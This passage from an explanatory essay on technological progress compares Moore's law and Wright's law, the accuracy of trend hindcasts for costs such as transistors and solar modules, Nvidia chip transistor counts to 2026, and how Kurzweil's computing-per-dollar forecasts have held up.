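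Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view to Brock. According to Mody, Kelly holds that the trend is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to change its pace. Mody compares Moore's law to economic regularities such as supply and demand, which depend on both physical scarcity and people's decisions. That comparison fits the evidence best, since neither the properties of silicon nor a shared expectation would have been enough alone to produce the trend.

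### Wright's law

If Moore's law has no fixed mechanism, forecasters may do better with a quantity closer to the cause than the calendar. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. In general form, *Wright's law* is

cost = B × Z^(−w)

where *Z* is cumulative production, *B* is a constant and *w* describes how quickly costs fall with experience. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

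Wright's law and Moore's law sound like rival theories, because one makes progress depend on production and the other on time. But suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Z = Z0 e^(rt), where *Z0* is its starting level and *r* its growth rate. Then

cost = B × Z0^(−w) × e^(−wrt)

and the cost also falls exponentially, at the rate *wr*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated these quantities for 51 products. Converted to percentages, some of their figures are:

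| Product | Cumulative production, growth per year | Cost reduction per doubling | Implied fall in cost per year | Actual fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Memory chips | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The last two columns would agree exactly for any product whose cumulative production grew at a perfectly steady rate, whatever caused its cost to fall. The close match for transistors therefore shows that production grew steadily, not that experience made them cheaper. Wind turbine production was much more erratic, and the match is worse.

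Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts if yearly production stops growing. Suppose factories make the same number of transistors each year for ten years, and each year's output equals 79 per cent of all the transistors made before that period. Cumulative production rises 8.9-fold, so Wright's law predicts a 6.4-fold fall in cost, while Moore's law predicts a fall of almost 150-fold.

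Testing which law is closer to the truth requires a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, because falling prices can also increase sales. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses the Second World War, when governments ordered military products because they needed them, not because they had become cheap. It finds that production experience and outside technological progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same were true of transistors, ten years of constant production would reduce their cost about 30-fold, which is between the two forecasts. The result suggests that neither law is complete, although wartime weapons may be a poor guide to chips.

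### Could cheaper products drive endless growth?

Wright's law also suggests a feedback loop, in which lower costs raise sales and higher sales reduce costs further. Let yearly production be proportional to cost^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Substituting Wright's law gives

dZ/dt = kZ^(wε)

This is the power-law equation with an exponent of wε, so production becomes infinite at a finite date if wε is above 1. For transistors, *w* is about 0.85, so ε would have to be above about 1.2.

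But total spending is cost times quantity, which is proportional to cost^(1−ε). If ε is above 1, spending rises without limit as the cost falls. Buyers would eventually have to spend more than the whole economy produces, so the loop must weaken before then unless the economy grows as fast as spending does. Cheap chips could contribute to an explosion by making the rest of the economy more productive, but their falling price alone is not enough.

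### How well trends forecast

Whatever causes these trends, researchers can test how well they would have worked as forecasts. They usually do this by *hindcasting*, which means fitting a curve to the data available in some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A rule based on yearly production alone did worse over short periods. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies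 as between laws.

Farmer and Lafond then derived how large the errors should be. In their version of Moore's law, costs follow a random walk around a steady decline. A bad year shifts the whole future path upwards, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old line. The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a year's surprise, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from not knowing the true slope. They become equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and beyond that point the uncertain slope matters more. If task lengths for AI follow the same kind of process, METR's record, which starts in 2019, supports forecasts of a few years much better than forecasts of decades.

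Real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because a good year tends to follow another good year. Allowing for this roughly doubles the squared error. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors, whose cost fell by 39 per cent a year over 38 years of data, the forecasts look like this:

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error, up or down | Error expressed as time |
|---|---|---|---|
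| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 years |

About a third of forecasts should miss by more than the typical error. They are still useful, because on such a steep curve a sixfold error is equivalent to being less than four years early or late.

Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents per watt, well below the central forecast.

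The tests probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, because the full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to exclude. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although few records were long enough to test this.

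Fitting a trend to a new technology is even harder, because there is hardly any record to use. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, notes that the cost reduction per doubling is impossible to measure or very uncertain for an emerging technology. Different parts of the same machine may also become cheaper for different reasons. A replacement for silicon chips would have the same problem, so silicon's long record would be little help in predicting how quickly its successor would improve.

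### Where chips stand in 2026

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives these transistor counts for its main products:

| Year | Product | Transistors in the package | Main pieces of silicon | Transistors per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 | 54 billion | 1 | 54 billion |
| 2022 | H100 | 80 billion | 1 | 80 billion |
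| 2024 | B200 | 208 billion | 2 | 104 billion |
| 2026 | Rubin | 336 billion | 2 | about 168 billion |

The number of transistors per package has doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's 1975 pace. But the number per piece of silicon has doubled only every 3.7 years. Each piece is about as large as lithography machines can print, so the 3.7-year figure mostly measures density. Nvidia has made up much of the difference by joining two pieces in one package, which gives buyers a more powerful product but does not by itself make a transistor smaller or cheaper.

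The newest manufacturing process offers a smaller gain. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025 and puts the improvement in density at about 15 per cent over the previous generation. (The name no longer refers to the size of any part of the transistor.)

Cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports of the increase per wafer between its last two generations range from 10 to 50 per cent. With 15 per cent more transistors in the same area, each would cost between 4 per cent less and 30 per cent more. Memory prices have risen steeply since late 2025 as AI data centres have bought up much of the supply.

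Computing power per dollar is still improving, because better designs get more work out of each transistor. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar, at a given numerical precision, rises about 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell much faster, by a factor of 13 a year. If hardware contributes a factor of 1.3, the remaining factor of 10 must come from better models, less precise arithmetic, more efficient use of the chips and lower profit margins. So the fall in AI prices is not a continuation of Moore's law, and could speed up or slow down independently of chip manufacturing.

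### Kurzweil's longer curve

Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar starts with mechanical calculators and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to chips. He argues that because the trend continued through four changes of technology, it should continue through a fifth when transistors can't shrink any further.

Kurzweil's chart does not extend Moore's original claim, which was about the number of components on a chip, because vacuum-tube computers have no chips. But it uses computing per dollar, which is a sensible unit for comparing such different machines. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Nordhaus and by Nagy's group that, like Kurzweil's, found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods. They suggest that a plain exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of up to about fifty years.

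However, separate exponentials can look like one accelerating curve, as in Hanson's history of world output. If computers improved slowly while they had moving parts and faster once they became electronic, a logarithmic chart of their progress would show two straight lines meeting in the 1940s, and would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

The years since Kurzweil drew his curve provide a better test. He thought the doubling time had fallen to about one year by 2005 and would keep falling, but Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is 2.6 years. In his 2001 essay, he also forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2025 listed at $2,000, or about $1,100 in 2001 money, and performs about 10^14 standard 32-bit operations per second. By that measure, the forecast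 was about 200 times too high. If we count the card's much less precise 4-bit operations instead, it was about seven times too high.

Kurzweil did not say how precise a calculation had to be, so either figure is defensible. At his assumed pace of at least one doubling a year, even the 200-fold gap would close in less than eight years. At 30 per cent growth a year, it would take about twenty years.
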